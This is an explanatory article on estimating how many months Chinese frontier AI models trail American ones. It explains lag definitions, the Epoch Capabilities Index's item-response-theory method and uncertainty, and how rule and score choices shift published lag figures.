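# Estimating how many months Chinese frontier AI models trail American ones

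## What a lag in months measures

The lag between Chinese and American artificial intelligence (AI) is an estimate of how many months the best AI models built in China trail the best built in the United States. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Government testing bodies, research institutes and bloggers publish estimates of the lag. By 2026 these estimates had fallen to a matter of months. In late 2022, some experts had put the American lead at three years or more, according to Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026).

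Estimates of the gap still disagreed in spring 2026. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a yearly survey of the field published in April by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, described the performance gap between the United States and China as "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead. On 1 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the US government, put the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated about eight months behind.

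Stanford and CAISI disagree partly because they used different tests. Stanford took its figure from a website where people vote for the better of two answers, while CAISI ran its own tasks in mathematics, science, coding, reasoning and computer security. They also reported different quantities, since Stanford's 2.7% is a difference in score at one moment and CAISI's eight months is a length of time. A small difference in score can take a long time to make up, so both figures could in principle be correct for the same pair of models.

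### Benchmarks and models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as olympiad problems or bugs to fix in real software, with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Once the best models score close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish between them, and further comparison requires a harder test.

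A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Developers release these models as either closed or open-weight. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's own service or programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter it.

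The main American developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), with xAI (Grok) and Meta also in the field. The Chinese developers most often mentioned are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), but the Chinese field is wider. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens in China.

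Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American frontier is closed. OpenAI has released open-weight models, though, and Alibaba offered its large Qwen3-Max only through an interface. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), the technology specialist Alvin Graylin argues that openness lets Chinese laboratories enlist developers around the world to test and improve their models. The split complicates measuring the lag, because a comparison of the two countries is very nearly a comparison of open models with closed ones.

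### Score gap and lag

A country's frontier on day *t* is the highest score among all its models released on or before that day. Mathematicians call this a running maximum. *U*(*t*) is the American frontier and *C*(*t*) is the Chinese one. Plotted against time, each frontier is a staircase that rises when a model sets a national record and stays flat in between. Its shape doesn't depend on which companies set the records.

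The score gap is the vertical distance between the staircases on a given day, *U*(*t*) − *C*(*t*), in points or per cent. The lag is a horizontal distance between them, in months, and takes two forms.

The backward-looking lag is the number of months since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. The forward-looking lag is the number of months from an American model's release until a Chinese model matches it.

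An invented example shows how these quantities behave. Suppose seven models come out over two years, all scored on one scale.

| Release date | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January, year 1 | United States | A1 | 100 |
| 1 January, year 2 | United States | A2 | 110 |
| 1 February, year 2 | China | C1 | 100 |
| 1 April, year 2 | China | C2 | 97 |
| 1 May, year 2 | United States | A3 | 120 |
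| 1 September, year 2 | United States | A4 | 130 |
| 1 October, year 2 | China | C3 | 120 |

Someone who took readings on four days of the second year would get the following.

| Date in year 2 | American frontier | Chinese frontier | Score gap | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 110 | 100 | 10 | 13 months |
| 1 June | 120 | 100 | 20 | 17 months |
| 30 September | 130 | 100 | 30 | 21 months, less a day |
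| 1 October | 130 | 120 | 10 | 5 months |

Model C2 scored below C1, so it changes nothing in the readings.

The score gap is 10 points on both 1 February and 1 October, but the lag is 13 months on the first date and 5 on the second because American progress sped up. American developers took a year to get from A1 to A2 and four months to get from A3 to A4, which is also a 10-point step. The extra month in each lag is the time since the latest American release. When progress is smooth, the lag is roughly the score gap divided by the rate at which the American frontier was climbing over that stretch, so a score gap can't be converted into months without knowing that rate. A 10-point gap is a lag of twelve months at 10 points a year and four months at 30 points a year.

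Epoch AI has published real figures for both the score gap and the lag between open-weight and closed models, using its own index of general capability. In October 2025 it reported an average gap of around 7 points and a lag of three months. For the period since January 2026 it reported 8 points and four months. One point therefore corresponded to a little under half a month at first and half a month later, but the lags are rounded to whole months, so the change is too small to read much into.

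The same lag in months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) measures models by the length of software task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. The post puts the doubling time for that length at about four months. At that pace, a model eight months behind succeeds half the time on tasks a quarter as long. If the doubling time were eight months, the same lag would mean tasks half as long.

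The backward-looking lag also grows by a day every day until a Chinese model sets a new record. From February to the end of September it rose from 13 months to almost 21, though no Chinese model got worse. Then C3 cut it to 5 months in a day. The lag is therefore near the top of its cycle in the week before a big Chinese release and near the bottom in the week after. An average over a long period smooths this out, but a single figure needs a date, which newspaper accounts often omit.

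New American releases at the top do not affect the backward-looking lag. When A4 arrived on 1 September, the score gap jumped from 20 to 30 points, but the lag kept growing by one day per day, as it would have without A4. A large American leap can leave the published lag unchanged from what it would otherwise have been for months. For example, scaling01 noted that Mythos Preview, a very strong Anthropic model from April 2026, had no effect on the backward-looking lag that July, because the best Chinese model scored far below it.

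The forward-looking lag does register such a leap, but it is only a forecast until a Chinese model matches the American one. C3 matched A3 on 1 October, five months after A3 came out on 1 May, so that lag is known. A4 has not yet been matched. The Chinese frontier rose 20 points between February and October, or 2.5 a month. If it keeps that pace, it will reach A4's score of 130 on 1 February of year 3, five months after A4's release. If the pace halves, it will get there on 1 June and the lag will be nine months. This dependence on assumptions is why most people who speak of "the gap" in months mean the backward-looking lag, as scaling01 observes. Completed forward-looking lags are still a useful record, and SPAR (2026), a research project on the two countries' frontiers, charts how many days China took to reach each level that an American model had set.

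### Five steps to an estimate

The invented example leaves out most of the work of estimating a lag, because it starts with one score per model and two of those scores happen to be equal. A real estimate takes five steps.

1. Choose the benchmarks. When Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 it published results on 35 of them. By scaling01's count, 24 tested either vision or the ability to act as an agent, and none tested computer security or work with very long documents. The estimator also has to decide whose scores to trust. SPAR found that developers report scores averaging 5 percentage points above independent results, with no significant difference between American and Chinese laboratories.

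2. Combine the scores into one number per model. The simple way is a weighted average, for which somebody has to pick the weights. The alternative is a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so that success on a hard test counts for more than success on an easy one.

3. Trace the two frontiers. This means deciding which models qualify. A preview that only selected customers can use may or may not count, and if it holds the record, the staircase changes shape.

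4. Match the models. Real scores almost never coincide. Had C3 scored 115, it would have fallen between A2 and A3, and its lag on 1 October would have been nine months counted from A2 or five counted from A3. The estimator can report either figure or both, or can fit a smooth line through each country's records and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. The blogger scaling01 prefers the lines because they reflect the longer trend, while conceding that they hide sudden breaks in it.

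5. Attach dates. The public release date is the usual choice because it is known. A model may have been at work inside its developer for weeks by then, and if that interval is longer in one country than in the other, the lag in public releases differs from the lag in what the laboratories actually have.

Each of these choices can change the result, some of them greatly. SPAR used three data sources and found gaps that differed nearly fivefold from one metric to another. scaling01 applied the same matching rule to two indexes and calculated that Kimi K3 trailed by less than two months on one and by more than four on the other. Two estimates may therefore differ by several months without either being wrong.

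### Uses of the number

CAISI measures the lag because the administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and assess the state of international competition in AI. The policy most closely tied to the result is export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and people who argue about the restrictions measure the gap in months. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has since made the same case in a paper on the two countries' prospects for 2028. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in the controls. In November 2026, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models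 were up to nine months behind and under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on copying. A measured lag cannot settle whether the controls work, because that depends on how large the lag would have been without them.

Security agencies have a more practical use for the lag. When a closed American model becomes good at finding flaws in software, its developer can monitor who uses it and cut off their access. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Defenders therefore have until an open model reaches the same level to repair the flaws, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has tried to estimate how long that is. According to NDTV, it found that leading Chinese open-weight models perform like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. To plan, defenders need the forward-looking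 lag, which is the time until an open model matches today's best closed one. The institute's figures are backward-looking, so they apply to today's models only if the pace holds.

The third use is to judge how much American developers could slow down without losing their lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a ChinaTalk interview that developers with a two-year lead could perhaps use six months of it to make their systems safe. All the 2026 estimates put the lead far below two years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) nonetheless called for slower gains in capability, and argued that coordination could achieve this without giving up the American lead.

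The current lag is a poor guide to whether that is possible. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Some of China's capability comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and some comes from the United States, through channels such as smuggled chips and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the American share is large, a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well, and today's lag understates the time available. If it is small, Chinese models would keep improving at their own pace and catch up as American progress slowed.

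## How the Epoch Capabilities Index scores models

Estimating how many months a Chinese model trails American ones requires scores for all of them on a single scale. Epoch AI publishes such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and used it to estimate that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. CAISI fits a simpler statistical model from the same family as the ECI's.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

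Epoch AI illustrates the index with three mathematics benchmarks. GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains practice papers for an exam used to qualify for the American mathematical olympiad, and FrontierMath contains problems that challenge professional mathematicians. Some of the scores are below, and a dash means Epoch had no score.

| Model | Released | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
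|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 11% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | – | 7% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | July 2024 | 82% | 3% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | – | 16% | 2% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | August 2025 | – | 87% | 25% |

GPT-4 beat the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B by ten points on GSM8K but trailed it by two on OTIS Mock AIME. Both models score at the floor of the second test, where a lucky answer or two decides the order. GPT-4 had almost reached the ceiling of GSM8K by March 2023, so that test can't be used to measure how much better GPT-5 is. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch, and models released years apart rarely both score in the middle range of the same benchmark, where scores are informative.

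The dashes are a second obstacle, since LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but they can be compared indirectly through models tested on more than one benchmark. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-8B were tested on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, so their results help estimate how much harder the second test is. The results of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 allow the same comparison between OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. Epoch AI uses overlaps like these to join about forty benchmarks into one long scale, a procedure it calls stitching.

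### Item response theory

Examiners face the same problem when students take different exams, because 60% on a hard exam may be a better result than 80% on an easy one. They address it with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that places students' abilities and questions' difficulties on one scale. IRT assumes that a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the difference between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. It estimates both together, rating questions as harder when only strong students get them right, and students as stronger when they get hard questions right. Although these estimates depend on each other, the data can constrain both because each student answers many questions and many students answer each question.

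The ECI puts AI models in the place of students and whole benchmarks in the place of questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

- *C* is the capability of the AI model. This is the number Epoch publishes as its ECI.
- *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- *α* is the slope of the benchmark, which sets how fast scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
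- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). It is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−2) is 0.12.

Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can behave differently. WeirdML, which asks for code to solve unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark therefore separates models of similar ability well, but only for a short time.

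Standard IRT uses the result on each question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used overall benchmark scores instead, because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. The paper acknowledges that this is a limitation. MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, counts as one item, and splitting it into two similar halves would double its weight. The ECI's weights therefore depend on how benchmark creators grouped their questions, even though nobody sets the weights by hand.

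### A worked example

Suppose two invented benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both have a slope of 0.1. Model P has scores on both, model Q only on Hard, and model R only on Easy.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Plain average | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 20% | 50% | 130 (fixed) |
| Q | – | 50% | 50% | 143.9 |
| R | 60% | – | 60% | 120.2 |

The last column comes from running the formula backwards, which gives *C* − *D* = ln(score/(1 − score))/*α*.

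1. P scored 80% on Easy. The logarithm of 0.8/0.2 is 1.39, and dividing by 0.1 puts P 13.9 points above Easy's difficulty. By the same sum, P's 20% on Hard puts it 13.9 points below Hard's.
2. If P's capability is 130, Easy has a difficulty of 116.1 and Hard one of 143.9.
3. Q scored 50% on Hard, so its capability equals Hard's difficulty, 143.9.
4. R scored 60% on Easy. The logarithm of 0.6/0.4 is 0.41, so R is 4.1 points above Easy, at 120.2.

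A plain average would rank R first and tie P and Q. The fitted scale instead puts Q nearly 24 points ahead of R, even though the two never took the same test. It also predicts that Q would score 94% (σ(0.1 × 27.7)) on the test it did not take.

The comparison between Q and R is fragile because P is the only link between them. Suppose P had been trained on some of Easy's questions and scored 90% instead of 80%. Easy's estimated difficulty would fall to 108.0, and R would drop to 112.1. The gap between Q and R would grow by eight points, even though their own benchmark results had not changed. Real data have many linking models, so any one bad score matters less, but a bias that many of them share would not average out.

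### Fitting and anchoring the scale

In the example the slopes were given, but Epoch has to estimate them too. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. After fixing the scale, they had 253 unknown numbers to estimate. Their software started with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one. It then adjusted them all together to minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

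The 179 models and 38 benchmarks give 6,802 possible scores, about four in five of which were missing. The method leaves missing scores out of the sum rather than guessing them or counting them as zeros, so a model's estimated capability depends only on the benchmarks it was tested on. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 10% and 90%. If a model qualifies, its scores outside that range count too.

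Developers choose which results to publish, so scores are often not missing by chance, and leaving them out can bias the index. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers' reports may be cherry-picked. It tries to reduce the bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad scores alike.

Benchmark scores alone cannot fix the scale, because adding five to every capability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models, and the scale has no maximum.

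Epoch says that a ten-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of software tasks that models could complete. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions dictate the intervals, as they do for IQ. That is correct, since replacing σ with a different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. The spacing matters for lag estimates based on trend lines or on dividing a score gap by points per year, but not for those based on finding the first American model to reach a Chinese model's score, which depend only on the order of the models, and no stretching can change that order.

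### What the intervals mean

Epoch replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one in November 2026. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Epoch made the change to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly. Least squares yields only one best set of values, so Epoch had estimated how far off the fitted curves might be by randomly resampling the scores and refitting the formula many times.

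The Bayesian version produces thousands of sets of values, each containing a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. Sets that fit the observed scores well appear more often. A model's published ECI is its average capability across the sets. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those capabilities, so if the formula is right, there is a 90% probability that the model's capability lies within it.

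Judging how well a set of values fits requires an estimate of how far real scores scatter around expected ones. Epoch models this scatter with a beta distribution, which only covers values between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is 2*s*√(*μ*(1 − *μ*)), where *μ* is the expected score and *s* is a noise level estimated separately for each benchmark. If *s* is ten percentage points, scores scatter by ten points around an expected 50%, by six around 90% and by two around 99%. The method assumes nothing about release dates, developers or computing power, so any trend over time or gap between countries comes from the benchmark scores.

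A beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch first clips these scores to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected to this step. The fit depends on the logarithm of a score's distance from 100%, which is −6.9 at 99.9% but −9.2 at 99.99%. Clipping at 99.99% would therefore make a perfect score raise a model's estimate more, even though the model's answers were the same. The strongest models have the most perfect scores, so the choice particularly affects estimates for frontier models.

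The anchors have no interval because their values are fixed by definition. The intervals for other scores describe positions relative to the anchors and tend to widen with distance from them. This was already true of the table Epoch AI published in September 2026, before the change of method.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 95.96 | 85.58–103.37 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.63 | 148.55–150.84 | 2.3 |
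| Kimi K3 | 157.33 | 154.74–159.70 | 5.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 | 6.4 |

The intervals for the top models are wide partly because the scale itself is uncertain. If the 20 points between the anchors represent a larger or smaller difference in capability than the fit implies, the scores of all the models above GPT-5 move together and keep their order. Two intervals can therefore overlap even when one model is very probably better. Epoch can check this directly by counting how often each model scores higher in the Bayesian sets.

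Kimi K3's interval is still wide for dating the model. The American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. The interval also covers only the kind of noise the formula allows for. It does not account for test questions that leaked into training data, or for how the score would change with a different choice of benchmarks.

### Revised scores

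Epoch fits all the data jointly, so adding a benchmark or model can change the scores of existing models. Tables Epoch published about a year apart show how much scores can change.

| Model | Table with data to autumn 2025 | Table of September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.24 | 145.84 | −0.4 |
| Grok 4 | 145.90 | 146.91 | +1.0 |
| o3 | 144.25 | 147.06 | +2.8 |
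| Qwen3-Max | 140.77 | 143.82 | +3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 139.70 | 141.97 | +2.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 134.87 | 140.58 | +5.7 |

The tables are built slightly differently. The earlier one lists each reasoning setting separately (the o3 figure is for high effort), while the later one has a single score per model, so new data may not explain the whole difference. Whatever the cause, the changes affect comparisons between countries. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, trailed OpenAI's o3 by 9.4 points in the first table and by 6.5 in the second. Among American models, Gemini 2.5 Pro led o3 by two points in the first table and trailed it by about one in the second. OpenAI released o3 seven weeks before that version of Gemini, so a revision that reverses their order can shift a lag by that much without any new release. Lags from different editions of the index shouldn't be mixed.

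### What goes into the index

The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch looks for tests that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, but it also keeps old ones so that it can measure early models. It leaves out leaderboards based on head-to-head votes, because the formula needs a score between 0 and 1.

Epoch itself ran five of the benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' dataset: FrontierMath; two sets of competition mathematics problems, OTIS Mock AIME and MATH Level 5; GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions; and SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. Scores for the other benchmarks came from outside sources. These benchmarks included common-sense tests from 2019, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and newer tests of operating a computer, doing office work in a simulated company, understanding video, breaking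 into computer systems, playing the factory game Factorio and writing stories. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

It also warns that the index probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Almost every model scores near zero on them, where the curve is flat, so it's impossible to tell from those scores how far away the steep part is.

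### How well it predicts

Across the whole dataset, the formula explained 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about ten percentage points. It fitted better on benchmarks with more data. The average share of variation explained (R²) was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-curve with straight lines cut off at 0% and 100%. These fitted just as well, with an R² of 0.87, so there is little reason in the data to prefer either shape.

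Ho and colleagues ran a stricter check against data from outside the index, the evaluation group METR's figures for how long a software task each model can complete. They used about 60% of the models METR had measured to relate capability to the logarithm of task length, then predicted the values for the remaining 40%. The index achieved an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, too few to give that figure much weight. The combined index does seem to capture something that most single benchmarks miss. METR's tasks are all about software, though, so the result doesn't show how well the index works in other fields.

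Next they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times and measured how fast the frontier advanced each time. On the paper's original scale, where 0.84 units separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5, the full data gave 0.55 units a year. The random subsets gave a median of 0.54, and 95% of them fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The pace of progress is therefore fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. A lag of a few months is harder to estimate because it depends on the positions of a handful of models, which this exercise did not test.

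In their last check, Ho and colleagues looked for gaming by comparing capabilities estimated from benchmarks that the big developers advertise with capabilities estimated from benchmarks they ignore. The advertised benchmarks gave scores 0.12 units higher, or about three ECI points. The difference could easily be chance (the average *p*-value was 0.22), but three points is two to three months of frontier progress, which would matter a great deal in a national comparison if only one country's models gained it. Epoch cites some evidence that open-weight models are tuned to benchmarks more aggressively than closed ones. If so, the index would understate how far open-weight models trail.

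### One ability or several

The index assumes that a single number can represent a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say this is not true, but defend it as a simplification that works. The main evidence for their position is that most benchmarks rank models similarly. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

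Those correlations somewhat overstate the support for the assumption. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2023 model, and Epoch AI notes that this pushes the correlations up when data are sparse and span long periods. Comparisons between countries involve models released months apart, for which test results may correlate less.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for what a single number leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation, then the one that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as a general ability should. The second captured much less and was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at office tasks,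 operating a computer and playing Factorio but poor at video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

The borderline component is hard to dismiss because it has kept turning up. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of locating photographs. The same split appeared at the frontier a year later. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's newest model scored 166 on the general index in September 2026, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the version of the index restricted to software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

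Researchers outside Epoch have fitted four abilities per model instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and old question-answering tests. Their version predicted withheld scores far better than a single-ability version did. Part of the improvement may come from including human test-takers, since people easily solve many puzzles that are hard for models. The data could also barely support four abilities. Only about 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs settled on different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each release in a product line tends to improve on the last. The scores therefore have more than one dimension, but nobody can yet measure the extra ones well enough to replace the index.

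Extra dimensions would distort a national comparison only if Chinese and American models had different mixes of strengths, because the lag would then depend on the mix of benchmarks. For example, a Chinese model might match the American frontier of four months ago in mathematics and of ten months ago in operating a computer, with American progress equally fast in both. An index would show a lag of five and a half months if it gave mathematics three quarters of the weight, and eight and a half months if it gave mathematics one quarter. Missing scores can also change the mix. A model that can't process images has no results on vision tests, so the index rates it only on what it can do.

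Specialisation among a country's models also affects the measured gap, because the general index favours the best all-rounder. A hypothetical Chinese model scoring 160 on every version of the index would have trailed the American frontier of September 2026 by six points overall. It would have trailed by at least ten points in mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra scored 170, and by at least seven in software, behind Fable 5.1.

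## How Epoch converts index scores into months

The ECI scores Chinese and American models on one scale. To convert the best Chinese model's score into a lag, Epoch AI finds the last day on which the best American score was no higher and counts the months since then. Epoch reports that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. It publishes the scores and dates it used, so anyone can repeat the calculation, change the rule for when two models count as equally good, or extend it to newer models.

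### The daily look-back

The procedure has four steps.

1. List, for each country, the models that had the country's highest ECI when they came out.
2. Drop the first model on each list. These are Meta's LLaMA-65B for the United States and Baichuan1-7B, from the company Baichuan, for China. The data start in January 2023, so the two models led their lists only because nothing older was on them, and Epoch doubts that either was at the true frontier.
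3. For each day, take the score of the best Chinese model so far and find the last day on which the leading American model was the same or worse. The lag is the time between the two days. Scores within one ECI point of each other count as the same.
4. Average the lag over all the days for which both countries have a value.

If *U* is the American frontier and *C* the Chinese one, as before, the third step is:

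lag on day *t* = *t* − *s*, where *s* is the latest day with *U*(*s*) ≤ *C*(*t*) + 1

Epoch therefore counts the lag from the date an American model first scores more than a point above the Chinese model. This matters when two models tie. In the invented example of seven models, C3 came out five months after A3 and equalled its score of 120, so the lag was five months. Epoch's rule would make it one month, because A3 remained the American leader until A4 came out on 1 September, a month before C3. Had C3 scored 115, between A2 and A3, both methods would have given five months.

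According to Epoch AI, the lag has ranged from four to 14 months. The 14 months are counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. The best Chinese model of early 2024, Yi-34B, scored 117.3 against GPT-4's 125.8, so the lag grew every day until DeepSeek-V2 came out on 7 May 2024.

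DeepSeek-V2 scored 125.5, slightly less than GPT-4, so it counted as a match only because of the one-point allowance. In the table that Epoch AI published in September 2026, the two models are 1.6 points apart. With those scores, the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 would be Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released a month after DeepSeek-V2, and the maximum lag would be 15 months.

The published minimum of four months is harder to reproduce. DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025 with a score of 139.3. Five weeks earlier, o1 had raised the American frontier from 136.4 to 142.3. Under the rule as worded, the lag that day was five weeks, far below four months. Epoch may instead have counted from the September 2024 release of o1-mini, the last American leader that R1 had matched, which gives 4.3 months. But applying that method to every day gives a lag of 18 months by September 2024, above the published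 maximum. Neither reading reproduces the whole range, so its minimum and maximum deserve less trust than the average.

### One day, several lags

On 31 December 2025, the highest Chinese score in Epoch AI's table was 145.28, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. With the one-point allowance, Qwen3-Max counted as matching any American model that scored up to 146.28. It therefore matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had led the index in early April 2025 with 144.03, but not OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.76. The lag is the 259 days, or 8.5 months, between o3's public release on 16 April 2025 and 31 December.

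Qwen3-Max scored 1.48 points below o3. If the allowance were 1.5 points instead of 1, o3 would count as matched, and the lag would run from the next American record, set by o3-pro, an enhanced version of o3 released on 10 June 2025. That model scored 148.75, about 3.5 points more than Qwen3-Max, so it would remain unmatched even with the wider allowance. The extra half point would shorten the lag by 55 days.

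| Allowance in ECI points | Last American leader matched | Next American leader | Lag on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Epoch's rule) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3, 16 April 2025 | 8.5 months |
| 1.5 | o3 | o3-pro, 10 June 2025 | 6.7 months |
| 3.5 | o3-pro | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 4.8 months |

Between these thresholds, changing the allowance doesn't change the lag, and allowances of zero and one both give 8.5 months. The lag jumps because the American frontier rises in steps, and each jump depends on one comparison between two uncertain scores. The lag also depends on which models are counted. If o3-pro were excluded as a variant of o3, the lag with a 1.5-point allowance would be measured from xAI's Grok 4 (released on 9 July, with a score of 147.42) and would be 5.7 months.

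Revised scores can also change the lag, even if the rule stays the same. By September 2026, Epoch AI had lowered Qwen3-Max's score to 143.82 and raised the score of DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, to 146.47. This made DeepSeek-V3.2 the highest-scoring Chinese model of 2025. It was within a point of o3, which now scored 147.06, so the lag for 31 December fell from 8.5 months to 6.7. Epoch had also lowered o3-pro's score to 147.51, which was 1.04 points above DeepSeek-V3.2's. If that gap had been 0.04 points smaller, the lag for the same day would have been 4.8 months.

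### How precisely a score fixes a date

Qwen3-Max's score is compatible with both a lag of about a year and no lag, because Epoch's interval for it in the original table runs from 139.81 to 153.20. At the bottom of that range, Qwen3-Max would have matched no model after o1-mini, and the lag, counted from o1's release on 17 December 2024, would be 12.5 months. At the top, it would have been within a point of Gemini 3 Pro, the American leader at the end of 2025 with 153.99, and there would have been no lag.

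The Chinese frontier was less uncertain than Qwen3-Max's score, because other Chinese models scored close to it and had narrower intervals. The next table applies the one-point rule to the ends of each interval, as of 31 December 2025, and holds the American scores at their central values.

| Chinese model | ECI | Interval | Lag at the two ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 145.28 | 139.81–153.20 | 0 to 12.5 months |
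| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (July 2025) | 145.26 | 141.93–148.42 | 4.8 to 9.2 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.05 | 142.80–146.99 | 6.7 to 9.2 months |

Two DeepSeek models also scored between 144.6 and 144.7, so five models from three companies were within 0.7 points of one another. If Epoch had overrated Qwen3-Max, correcting its score would barely lower the Chinese frontier, since the July version of Qwen3 was only 0.02 points behind, but correcting an underrated score would raise the frontier because it is always the highest score.

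Taking the highest of several uncertain scores also biases each country's frontier estimate upward, because the top model's score is often too high by chance. The two errors partly cancel when the countries are compared, but less so if one country has more models near the top or models with fewer benchmark results.

### Open-weight and closed models

Epoch uses a similar look-back to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In October 2025, it reported an average lag of three months since January 2023. In 2026, it reported a lag of four months and a score gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points, for the period from 1 January to 28 May.

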